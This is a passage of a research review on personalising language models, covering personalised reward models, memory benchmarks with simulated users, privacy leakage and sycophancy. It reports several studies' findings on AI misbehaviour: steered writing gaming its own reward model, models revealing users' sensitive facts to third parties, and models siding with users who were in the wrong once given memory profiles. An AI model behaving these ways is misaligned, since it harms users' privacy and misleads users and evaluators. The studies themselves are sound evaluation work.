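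With four types, VPL had collapsed completely, and none of the numbers in its vector varied between users. The swap-guided method gained about five points. With two types, 91% of the numbers in VPL's vector varied, but VPL still did no better than a single reward model. Preventing collapse is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since a vector can differ between users without helping to predict their choices. These users are simpler than real ones, because each belongs to one of a few types and GPT-4's scores determine their choices.

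### A persona that people can read

SynthesizeMe, from Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describes the user in words instead of a vector, in three steps:

1. A language model sees two answers that the user compared, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It does this ten times with different samples of the user's choices, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some other choices it has held back.
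2. The model turns these explanations into a short persona, such as a description of someone who likes structured answers that cover several points of view.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system tries different selections of past choices and keeps the most informative ones as examples.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of an LLM judge, which predicts what the user will prefer next. The held-back choices make it possible to decide between explanations that fit one choice equally well, such as "likes short answers" and "dislikes mushrooms", because only one of them is likely to predict the user's other choices.

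Ryan and colleagues tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, and only requests that seemed to leave room for personal taste and answer pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed. They also dropped PRISM pairs that the participant had rated nearly equally on a scale from 1 to 100. The scores below are for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Random guessing would score 50%.

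| What the judge had in its prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The past choices produced all of the gain, and using the persona alone was slightly worse than using neither. The margins of error are about four points for Chatbot Arena and just over one for PRISM. Personas did raise an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2% when a larger model had worked out the instructions for writing them. As with the profile summaries of people's writing, examples seem to preserve details that a description leaves out.

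The personas were also only loosely specific to their users. PRISM participants had stated what they wanted from a language model, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether the personas matched these statements. The larger Llama model's personas matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's about 46% to 47% of the time. Much of a typical persona would evidently suit many people, which is easy to check because the personas are readable text.

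*Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports a less favourable result for using SynthesizeMe to choose what a user sees. SynthesizeMe's judge had to pick, from 64 drafts, the one closest to a text the user had written. It achieved only 1–2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and a judge without the persona did no worse. This doesn't contradict SynthesizeMe's results on predicting choices, because SynthesizeMe isn't trained to find the draft closest to a user's own text. But it suggests that a persona that predicts choices between two answers may be of little help in selecting from a larger set.

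### Against a single reward model

Ryan and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on a large pool of choices, without data on who made them. It beat every persona and every personalised reward model in their comparison. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised these scores by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

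The next table gives results from three studies on PRISM, for users whose choices were not part of the main training data. PAL, another personalised method, represents each user by an ideal point and scores answers by their distance from it. The studies selected their data differently, so results can only be compared within a row.

| Study | One reward model for all | VPL | PAL | LoRe | PReF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
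| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0%, disputed | not tested |
| Ryan and colleagues, eight billion weights | 64.3% | 58.2% | 54.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Rezk and colleagues, full test set | 64.5% | 60.3% | 62.5% | 56.5% | 62.7% |

Apart from the disputed figure for LoRe, the single reward model performs best in every comparison. In Ryan and colleagues' study, that model had the advantage of more training data. Rezk and colleagues trained all their methods on data from the same people, so their result is harder to dismiss.

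They emphasise a larger gap, 77.9% for the single model against 52.8% to 74.3% for the personalised ones. These figures come from one held-out choice for each of 139 people, so the full test set is more reliable. On the full set, the personalised methods range from 49.1% to 62.7%, and the best is within two points of the single model. These results suggest that personalisation brought no gain on PRISM and that some methods made results substantially worse.

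Personalisation worked on another dataset, TLDR, in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Rezk and colleagues found that PAL predicted 87.0% of new users' choices and LoRe 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for the single model. Each of these users had supplied about 100 choices, which reflected simple preferences about style. New users in PRISM had supplied about 15 choices on average, often about values or politics. Because the datasets differ in both the amount of data per person and the kind of preference, it is unclear from this comparison which matters more.

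Rezk and colleagues changed some of the methods they tested. Their reward models for PRISM started from a language model with only half a billion weights, while LoRe originally used a much larger model already trained to judge answers. They also altered PReF so that it could score a single answer. A stronger starting model might help the personalised methods, though it would help the single model too.

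### Better ranking without better writing

Predicting a choice is only useful if it leads to better answers. Retraining the language model for each user would be expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used the reward model to steer an unchanged language model as it wrote. At each step, the system looks at the most likely next tokens and adds the two models' scores:

score(token) = log P(token) + λ × reward

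The number λ sets how strongly the reward model influences the output. The reward model's task is difficult because it must score unfinished sentences after being trained on complete answers.

The Pref-LaMP dataset was built from the paper-title task in LaMP to test whether the writing improved. In each pair, the chosen title is the author's own, and the rejected one belongs to another paper with a similar abstract. The reward models learn from these pairs and then help to write titles for new abstracts. The table shows results for a language model with seven billion weights.

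| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | ROUGE-1 of the new titles |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation or reward model | not applicable | 0.455 |
| One reward model for all | 85.0% | 0.460 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 0.460 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 0.411 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 0.458 |
| Random past choices in the prompt | not applicable | 0.474 |
| Retrieved past choices in the prompt | not applicable | 0.489 |

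Two reward models that differed by almost 20 points in ranking accuracy produced equally good titles. The alternating version of LoRe ranked as accurately as any method but produced worse titles than using no reward model, though its results varied widely between runs. Most papers choose a method by its ranking accuracy, which would have been a poor guide here.

The simplest method, putting a few of the user's past choices in the prompt, beat every reward model when the language model had at least three billion parameters. Reward models did slightly better with smaller language models, which are worse at learning from examples in a prompt. The larger models' results fit Ryan and colleagues' finding that past choices helped the judge more than personas did.

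Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personal taste, however. A reader who knows nothing about the author could often match the right title to the abstract by its subject, which probably explains why a single reward model shared by all users ranked 85% of the pairs correctly. ROUGE also scores a generated title by its resemblance to the published one, which has the same drawbacks here as in LaMP. The finding that a method's ranking accuracy and the quality of its writing can diverge is more reliable than the order in which the methods placed.

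Rezk and colleagues also show that a study can miss the problem if it uses the same reward model to steer the writing and to score the result, as some earlier work did. By that measure, one generic reward model improved 99.8% of the titles, but their ROUGE-1 score fell slightly, from 0.455 to 0.452, because the system had learned to write what the reward model scores highly. Newer benchmarks have begun to check for this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how well reward models rank answers with how well a system performs when it uses them.

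### When a population teaches its own features

These conflicting results lead Kang, in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), to ask when personalised learning should work in theory. Kang's theorem is about regret in systems like LoRe and PReF, which learn the shared features and every user's weights together. Regret is the reward that users lose when the system's top-ranked answer isn't the best one for them.

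If the users are diverse enough, a simple strategy keeps the total expected regret below a fixed limit however long the system runs. The strategy refits the model to all the choices so far and favours the answers the model scores highest. Without enough diversity, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices for every method in a broad class.

Users are diverse enough when their weight vectors together cover every direction in which a mistake in the features could change the best answer. The system learns its features from people's choices, so it can only detect a mistake that affects someone's choices.

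Suppose the features are again brevity and warmth, and three users have weights (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). None of them cares about warmth, so if the network measures it wrongly, their scores don't change and no number of their choices will correct the error. If the third user's weights were (1, 2) instead, a one-point error in warmth would shift that user's scores by two points. That user's choices would start to contradict the model's predictions, and training could correct the feature.

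With two features, brevity and warmth, it is enough that the users' weight vectors do not all lie on one line through the origin. Users can disagree without meeting this condition. Users at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) want opposite things, but their vectors lie on one line and they reveal nothing about warmth. Users at (1, 0) and (1, 1) meet the condition even though both like brevity, because together they cover both features.

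Covering every direction is sufficient but not always necessary. If nobody cares about warmth, a mistake about warmth can't change anybody's best answer, so it costs these users nothing. It would matter to a new user who likes warmth, but the theorem covers only a fixed group. It also assumes that:

- each user's reward is exactly a weight vector multiplied by the shared features, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two answers;
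- the group of users is finite, and users and requests keep arriving in the same proportions;
- the true features and weights are among those the system is able to learn, and these form a bounded, continuous family;
- for every user and request, one answer is the best by at least some fixed margin.

The margin is hard to accept for text because changing one word of the best answer usually gives another that is almost as good. Kang argues that differences too small to notice can be treated as ties.

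The assumptions also seem to make the diversity condition nearly redundant. Diversity fails only if two versions of the model give nearly the same scores to every answer, for every user, yet disagree about which answer is best. But if the best answer always leads by a fixed margin, versions with nearly equal scores must agree on it. Kang's result for data collected in advance, where expected regret falls exponentially as choices accumulate, assumes the margin and the bounded family but not diversity. The theorem is therefore a good argument that learning can be fast under these conditions, but a weaker argument that diversity is the reason.

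It also does not explain why a single reward model did so well on PRISM, because it concerns how quickly a personalised system learns and does not compare that system with an unpersonalised one. Kang's experiments simulated ten users and ten features over 400,000 rounds. Regret had levelled off within the first 200,000 rounds, or about 20,000 choices per user, whereas Rezk and colleagues had about 15 choices from each new user in PRISM.

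## Tests with simulated users and long histories

An assistant that has talked with someone for months should use what it has learned, but researchers have few long records of real conversations to test this on. WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models, averages only 2.5 turns per user (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*). Most benchmarks for long histories therefore use invented people.

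### How to build a simulated user

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 1,000 preferences of invented users. One of their examples concerns hay fever, and the steps are typical:

1. The researchers take a persona with a nationality, a background and dozens of preferences, one of which is a pollen allergy.
2. A language model writes a short conversation that reveals the allergy. The user might state it, or might ask for help with an email that mentions sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
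3. The researchers mix this conversation into a history of about 80 by the same persona, most of them on other subjects.
4. They feed the history to the system and then make a request that the allergy should affect but that doesn't mention it, such as a place and a packing list for a spring picnic.
5. An LLM judge that knows about the allergy decides whether the answer takes it into account.

When researchers plant a fact in a simulated user's history, such as an allergy, they know what the system should remember and can tell for certain when it fails. They can also give the same history to many systems or change only one detail, which is rarely possible with real histories.

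Because the user is simulated, a judge can check that a picnic suggestion avoids pollen, but not whether a real person would have been satisfied with it or would have wanted the assistant to bring up their health. The researchers also write each request to make the preference matter, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often personalisation would help in ordinary use.

Two earlier benchmarks, PrefEval and PersonaMem, follow much the same plan. PrefEval tests whether a model can infer, retain and apply preferences over long, multi-session conversations. According to *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), PrefEval doesn't test whether the model can leave out a preference where it would be inappropriate. The first version of PersonaMem tested both what a model knew about a user and how it behaved, but on different preferences, so if a model ignored a preference, the results didn't show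 whether it had forgotten it. The second version has 999 personas and adds preferences that users only imply, but it drops the questions about what the model knows. Tests with both versions showed that models tend to expect people to match the stereotypes of their demographic group.

Feng and colleagues took their personas from the second version of PersonaMem, so their results also give some idea of how newer models handle this material.

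### Recalling a preference and acting on it

Feng and colleagues gave every preference two tests. The Know test asks about it directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test makes a request like the one about the picnic. From the two results they calculate a utilisation rate:

utilisation rate = preferences that pass both tests ÷ preferences that pass the Know test

Each preference came in three versions, in which the user stated it outright, mentioned it in passing or only implied it. Without any history, the models answered fewer than 3% of the Know questions correctly, so guessing explains very little of their recall.

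Four of the 16 systems were ordinary models given the whole history, about 30,000 tokens, in the prompt. The other 12 added a memory to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Some of these only search the old conversations, while others reorganise the history as it arrives. Mem0 uses a language model to extract short facts from each conversation and stores them in a searchable database and a graph of their connections. It then fetches the facts that seem most relevant to each request. Zep builds a graph that also records when things happened. Letta (also called MemGPT) gives the model control over what stays in its prompt and what moves to storage. Self-RAG has the model choose whether to search, then check its draft against what it found.

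The table gives results for eight of the systems. The last column averages the utilisation rates for the three versions.

| System | Recalled, stated outright | Recalled, mentioned in passing | Recalled, implied | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
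| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o-mini with BM25 search | 86.7% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with embedding search | 97.6% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Self-RAG | 94.2% | 25.0% | 53.8% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |

Even the best system acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. The memory system Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 16.3% to 54.6%, which brought the older model close to Gemini 3.1 Flash. Zep, another memory system, lowered recall. With it, GPT-4o-mini recalled only 52.9% of the preferences that users had stated outright, far fewer than when it read the whole history.

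Most systems recalled implied preferences better than ones mentioned in passing. Feng and colleagues explain that a conversation implying an allergy is still about related matters, such as windy days and tablets, whereas a passing mention comes up in a conversation about something else.

The averages combine versions with very different results. In four of the five preference categories, Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 78% to 88% of the preferences it recalled that users had stated outright. Mem0 acted on about 72% of the recalled preferences that users had stated outright and about 46% of those they had not.

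To find out why recalled preferences went unused, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which Mem0 had passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first put the original conversation in the prompt. If the model then acted on the preference, the search had caused the failure. If it didn't, they stated the preference in plain words. If the model succeeded only then, it had failed to pick the preference out of the conversation. If it still failed, it could not apply the preference.

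| How the user revealed the preference | Cases | Search missed it | Model missed it in the conversation | Model didn't apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |

Only about 117 of the failures (16%) were cases where the model had the preference stated plainly in its context but didn't apply it. Mem0 had recalled about 1,800 preferences in all. Much of the gap between recalling a preference and applying it therefore comes from the difference between the two questions. "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" leads the search to the right fact, while a request about a picnic may not. A hard constraint, such as the nut allergy, is safer where the model will always read it.

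The Act test is also noisier than the Know test. The judge passes an answer if it reflects the preference more than a generic answer written without the history, so an answer can fail because that generic answer was just as suitable. An answer can also pass by luck. In one category, GPT-4o-mini recalled 8.2% of the preferences that users had mentioned in passing but passed the Act test on 20.2% of them.

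Feng and colleagues emphasise that health preferences, which can be dangerous to ignore, had the lowest utilisation rate on average. But that average mostly reflects the 13 systems that use GPT-4o-mini. Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 71.3% of the health preferences it recalled and 57.1% of the neutral ones, such as a liking for quiet mornings with tea. Gemini 3.1 Flash also did better on health preferences (61.8% against 51.6%), while GPT-4o did much worse (15.5% against 34.4%). Weak models seem to have particular trouble working out what a medical fact implies for a request about something else.

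### Histories made of behaviour

People also reveal themselves through what they buy and where they go. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 150 simulated users, each with 12 weeks of app records on clothing, food, housing and travel. There are 143,008 records in total, and each user makes two requests. The researchers generated the records around anonymised logs from a large commercial service, then removed the real logs. Using the real logs this way brought the simulated users' timing and spending closer to those of real people.

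In one example, a user asks for boarding advice at 06:42. The records include a flight at 08:35, a can of sunscreen spray bought at the airport that morning and a night in a hotel's children-themed family room. A good answer warns that security may not allow the spray, mentions priority boarding for families and tells the user to hurry.

An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on how much of the relevant information it covers and on how deeply it personalises the advice, and the overall score is the average of the two. For depth, a generic answer gets 2, and an answer that mentions the user's records but gives advice that would suit anybody gets 3. An answer gets 4 if the advice would have to change for a different user, and 5 if it combines several pieces of evidence to infer a need the user hasn't stated.

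The table shows four of the 19 models. "Relevant records" means that the researchers selected the right records for the model, help that no real system could rely on.

| Model | No records | All records | Relevant records | 30 retrieved records | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.03 | 2.76 | 3.08 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.14 | 2.42 | 3.12 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.27 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
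| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.25 | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 | 2.90 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the best score with full logs, 3.90, as evidence of a bottleneck. This score could equally count as a fairly good result, since it is much closer to the score for advice that fits only this user than to the score for the generic answers the same model gave without records.

Irrelevant records hurt the weaker models most. Selecting the right records raised Qwen3-32B's score by 0.70 but Gemini's by only 0.12. The strongest models also did much better with all of a user's records, about 950 on average, than with 30 retrieved by search. *Less Is Personal* found that answers got worse with more than five retrieved records, so how much history to include seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. Model size alone doesn't determine this, because Qwen3-32B did worse with all the records than the versions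 with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Many requests require evidence from more than one area of a user's life. On these requests, Kimi-K2.6 scored 4.14 with all the relevant evidence and 3.11 with evidence from only one area. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lost much less because it had gained little from the extra evidence.

### Real conversations with planted questions

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead. Its 2,500 long dialogues, of 6 to 249 turns, were selected from WildChat. A language model listed what each dialogue revealed about the user, and human annotators checked the lists. GPT-5.2 then wrote the test questions and reference answers, and people checked these too. The histories are real, but the users never asked the questions or saw the answers. The selection also favours people who reveal a lot, since each dialogue had to contain at least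 one implied fact or preference.

Some models found almost none of the facts that real users had only hinted at. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the facts that users had given directly but only 0.3% of those they had given indirectly. DeepSeek-v3.2, which reasons before it answers, found 54% of the direct facts and 47% of the indirect ones.

Search was another weak point. The researchers hid one relevant memory among 1,000 others and gave each system a request that called for it. BM25 found the memory 21% of the time, a small embedding model 49%, and DeepSeek-v3.2, which read all the memories, 95%. BM25 remained competitive in LaMP, where an old email often shares words with the new one, but a fact about someone's life often has no words in common with the request it bears on.

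Xiao and colleagues also tested seven memory systems, all built on GPT-4.1-mini. EverMemOS raised the share of answers that followed the user's implied preferences from 50% to 79%, while Mem0 lowered it to 41%. When checked against the annotators' lists, 45% of Mem0's stored facts were correct, compared with 5% of EverMemOS's. But EverMemOS had captured 93% of the listed facts and Mem0 only 69%. Irrelevant entries evidently did less harm to the answers than missing facts.

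All seven memory systems did worse than GPT-4.1-mini alone at separating role-play from facts about the user. People often use chatbots for role-play, and a middle-aged professional who once played a student doesn't want that role listed on a CV. GPT-4.1-mini passed 26% of the tests, and none of the memory systems passed more than 22%. When a system reduces a conversation to facts, it probably loses the signs that the user was playing a part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84% without a memory system, so a better base model may help more with this problem than a better memory system.

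### Why compression helps in one test and hurts in another

Know/Act makes Mem0 look very effective, while the other two benchmarks suggest that it does harm.

| Benchmark and base model | Whole history | Retrieved text | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know/Act, GPT-4o-mini (utilisation rate) | 16.3% | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| LUNAR, GPT-4o-mini (score out of 5) | 2.76 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| AlpsBench, GPT-4.1-mini (preferences followed) | 50% | not tested | 41% |

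Across all 19 models in LUNAR, raw retrieval beat Mem0 by 0.21 points on average. The studies mostly used different base models, but that can't fully explain their conflicting results, because Know/Act and LUNAR both used GPT-4o-mini, and the three methods rank in opposite orders with it.

The data and the task probably matter more. In Know/Act, the useful part of a conversation is a single preference, and a short note such as "allergic to pollen" preserves nearly all of it. Extracting such facts in advance also helps because models failed most often at picking the preference out of the conversation. LUNAR's app records are already short, and the useful part is often a detail such as the time of a flight. Its requests also tend to need several records together, so if a summary drops a departure time, the model cannot work out that the user is late.

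The instructions also differed. Know/Act's system prompt described the model only as a helpful personal assistant, while LUNAR's instructions were to analyse the user's history thoroughly and base recommendations on it. GPT-4o-mini's 16.3% may therefore partly reflect the lack of an instruction to use the information it had, and a list of short facts about the user may have worked as a hint.

LUNAR's comparison between retrieval and Mem0 isn't fully controlled either. The two used different embedding models, and one fetched 30 records while the other fetched 50 facts. These differences could explain part of the 0.21-point gap. The safest conclusion is that developers should test compression on the kind of history their product will hold.

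### Knowing when to leave a preference out

The sample answer to LUNAR's boarding question, which got full marks for personalisation, opens by telling the user which shop they had visited that morning and when. Some travellers would find that useful, but others would feel watched.

Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge score the same models' answers for privacy, deducting points for listing people's movements or labelling them as, say, budget-conscious. Models that personalised more tended to score worse. Gemini 3 Flash, the best at personalisation, scored below the middle of the privacy scale. Kimi-K2.6 personalised almost as well and scored above the middle, so the trade-off is not strict, at least by the judge's scores.

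Over-personalisation means using information about somebody where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful. *OP-Bench* (2026) divides it into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user too much). In its 1,700 test cases, over-personalisation was widespread once a system had a memory. Existing ways of correcting answers afterwards helped only a little and often made useful personalisation worse.

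BenchPreS tests whether a model can tell when a preference applies. Each of its ten simulated users has five preferences about how the assistant should write, such as a humorous tone or a nickname, among about 150 other facts. In 39 situations, the model has to write to someone else on the user's behalf, such as a tax official or a loan officer. Bold headings might be fine in a letter about a tax discrepancy, for example, but jokes are not. Three annotators decided which preferences suited each situation, and the benchmark includes only the cases on which all three agreed.

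Yoon and colleagues measured how often models applied preferences that suited the situation and how often they applied those that didn't. They then repeated the test, instructing the models to use only preferences appropriate to the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
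| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. One loan application in the study opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models tested could list every preference when asked, so forgetting did not cause these errors.

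Yoon and colleagues rightly conclude that prompting doesn't fully solve the problem, since about one in eight unsuitable preferences remained even in the best result. But one added instruction removed most of Gemini's and Claude's errors and lowered their results on suitable preferences by less than four percentage points. These models can evidently work out what suits a loan officer but often don't unless instructed to. The stored preferences were also ambiguous. If a profile lists a liking for *responses* in the style of a school newsletter, it's unclear whether a letter the model drafts for a lawyer counts as a response.

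### Telling other people too much

Needlessly mentioning a user's medical condition could do more harm than putting a joke in their loan application. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), whose data BenchPreS later adapted, measures how often models reveal such sensitive facts. Each of its ten invented users has about 147 facts on record, covering matters such as income, health and legal trouble, and the model writes messages for about 45 tasks. Whether a fact is private depends on the recipient. A doctor needs to know about a user's high blood pressure but not their income, and the reverse is true for a financial adviser.

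GPT-5 labelled each combination of fact and task while playing three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. The benchmark counts only the combinations on which all three agreed, so it is limited to clear cases, as judged by GPT-5. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the published data because many labels are missing, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the missing labels may belong to cases that Mireshghallah and colleagues left unlabelled on purpose.

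They used two measures. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message includes. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model reveals where it shouldn't at least once across all the tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
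| Qwen3-32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A violation rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something. The measure counts a fact as leaked after a single slip, so it rises with every message. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact each time, the chance that it does so at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fact is out of place in 30 tasks and the model writes five messages for each, a 0.2% risk per message gives a 26% chance of at least one leak. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks with one attempt each, and 25.1% with five attempts. A cumulative rate is a sensible measure of a risk that builds up over years of use, because nobody can take back a disclosure, but it is a poor guide to how any one message will turn out.

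GPT-4o leaked the least partly because it shared the least information overall, leaving out more than half of what the recipient needed. Models usually identified the relevant area of life but not the relevant details within it. An instruction to protect privacy worked less well here than a similar instruction did in BenchPreS, because models responded by sharing either everything or nothing. It is probably easier to leave out jokes and emojis, as BenchPreS requires, than to decide which of 20 financial facts a landlord needs.

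*Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after fine-tuning them to be more helpful. It found that the fine-tuning had unintentionally made them worse at telling necessary disclosures from inappropriate ones.

### Profiles and agreement

A profile may also make an assistant less likely to tell people they are wrong. Jain and colleagues tested this with real histories. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten invented conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

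The study compared answers written with no history, with the student's conversations in the prompt, and with a memory profile that a model extracted from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
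| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the user's side in under a third of cases without a profile and in about three-quarters with one. But the profile, unlike the conversations, came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues think the instruction may have mattered more than the information. Giving the models the same instruction with another student's profile would help separate the two effects.

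Some of the increase in sycophancy does not depend on information about the user. Synthetic conversations with no personal information about the students raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. In the last two models, the students' own conversations had a similar effect. Any long prompt seems to make some models more agreeable, so a test that compares a full history with an empty prompt will exaggerate the effect of personal information.

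Personal information did affect some of the models' explanations of political issues. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their views, without knowing which ones drew on their history. On average, having the history made no significant difference. But when a model had guessed a student's views correctly, its explanations moved towards them, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale if the guess was very accurate.

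*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares memory systems with plain chat history, which is a fairer test than comparing them with no memory. Across three memory systems and five models, models were more likely to side with a user's mistaken belief when they used a memory system than when they were given the chat history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts from conversations. This may be because a stored belief loses the doubts and corrections that surrounded it in the conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compares memory systems with both the full history and no memory, so it can show whether an error comes from the user's history itself or from how the system stored it.

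## Studies with real people

Few studies of personalisation ask real users what they think. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers from ACL 2025 and found only two that did. Seventeen of the papers used LLM judges, but only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Researchers who do recruit people often ask them to rate answers meant for somebody else.

### Real conversations, read by strangers

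*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang et al.) splits personalisation into three stages: extracting attributes of the user from old chats, choosing the ones that matter for a new request, and using them in the answer. The data covers 550 conversations by 50 real users, with human ratings at every stage.

Zhang and colleagues hired three people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to read the chats and give those ratings on the users' behalf.

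Llama-3.3-70B extracted attributes such as "user is a Java developer" from real conversations, and the raters marked each one as plausible, uncertain or wrong. They also rated attributes extracted from three synthetic datasets, including PrefEval. An additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations were problematic. The model overgeneralised, made claims that the visible text didn't support (20.3% of the problem cases) and mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user (16.1%). For example, it concluded from a request for a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

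The raters agreed only modestly with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They could judge whether a chat supported an attribute, but not whether the attribute was true. Someone who asked for one French translation may really be learning French, and only that person could have told them.

To catch these errors, Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the raters' labels. It caught 93% of the problematic attributes, and 59% of those it flagged were in fact problematic. The system then sent flagged attributes back to the first model to revise or remove. In a test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to above 90%. Some of the improvement may come from vaguer wording, since "has asked about French" is safer than "is learning French" but less useful. The study didn't test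 whether the revised attributes led to better answers.

**Choosing relevant attributes.** The raters then saw attributes paired with 41 requests from another dataset and decided whether each attribute should affect the answer. They selected the attribute about 20% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for five language models. Most raters considered the attribute irrelevant in more than 60% of the models' selections. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, selected a user's creativity as a reason to change its explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory.

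The models agreed with one another (kappa 0.60) more than the raters did (0.43), and much more than they agreed with the raters (0.30). A second or third LLM judge is therefore a poor check on the first, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on the raters' decisions helped more. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the share of the attributes it chose that the raters considered relevant from 27% to 61%, but lowered the share of relevant attributes it found from 94% to 67%.

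The users had never made these requests. Someone who asks about modes and scales usually has a reason, such as a guitar lesson or an exam, and that reason might make other attributes relevant.

**Writing the answer.** In the last stage, the models received only attributes that most raters had considered relevant, so mistakes from earlier stages could not affect the result. The raters compared a generic answer with a personalised one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones, including ties. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. Personalisation slightly improved the answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 slightly worse.

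The result is discouraging for anyone who expects personalisation to improve most answers, but the judges were strangers rather than the users themselves. A user might value a small adjustment that a stranger wouldn't notice, or be annoyed by an attribute that a stranger had no reason to doubt. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that the user should ideally be the judge.

### What LLM judges reward

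The same answers also went to five LLM judges. The table compares their scores with the raters'.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

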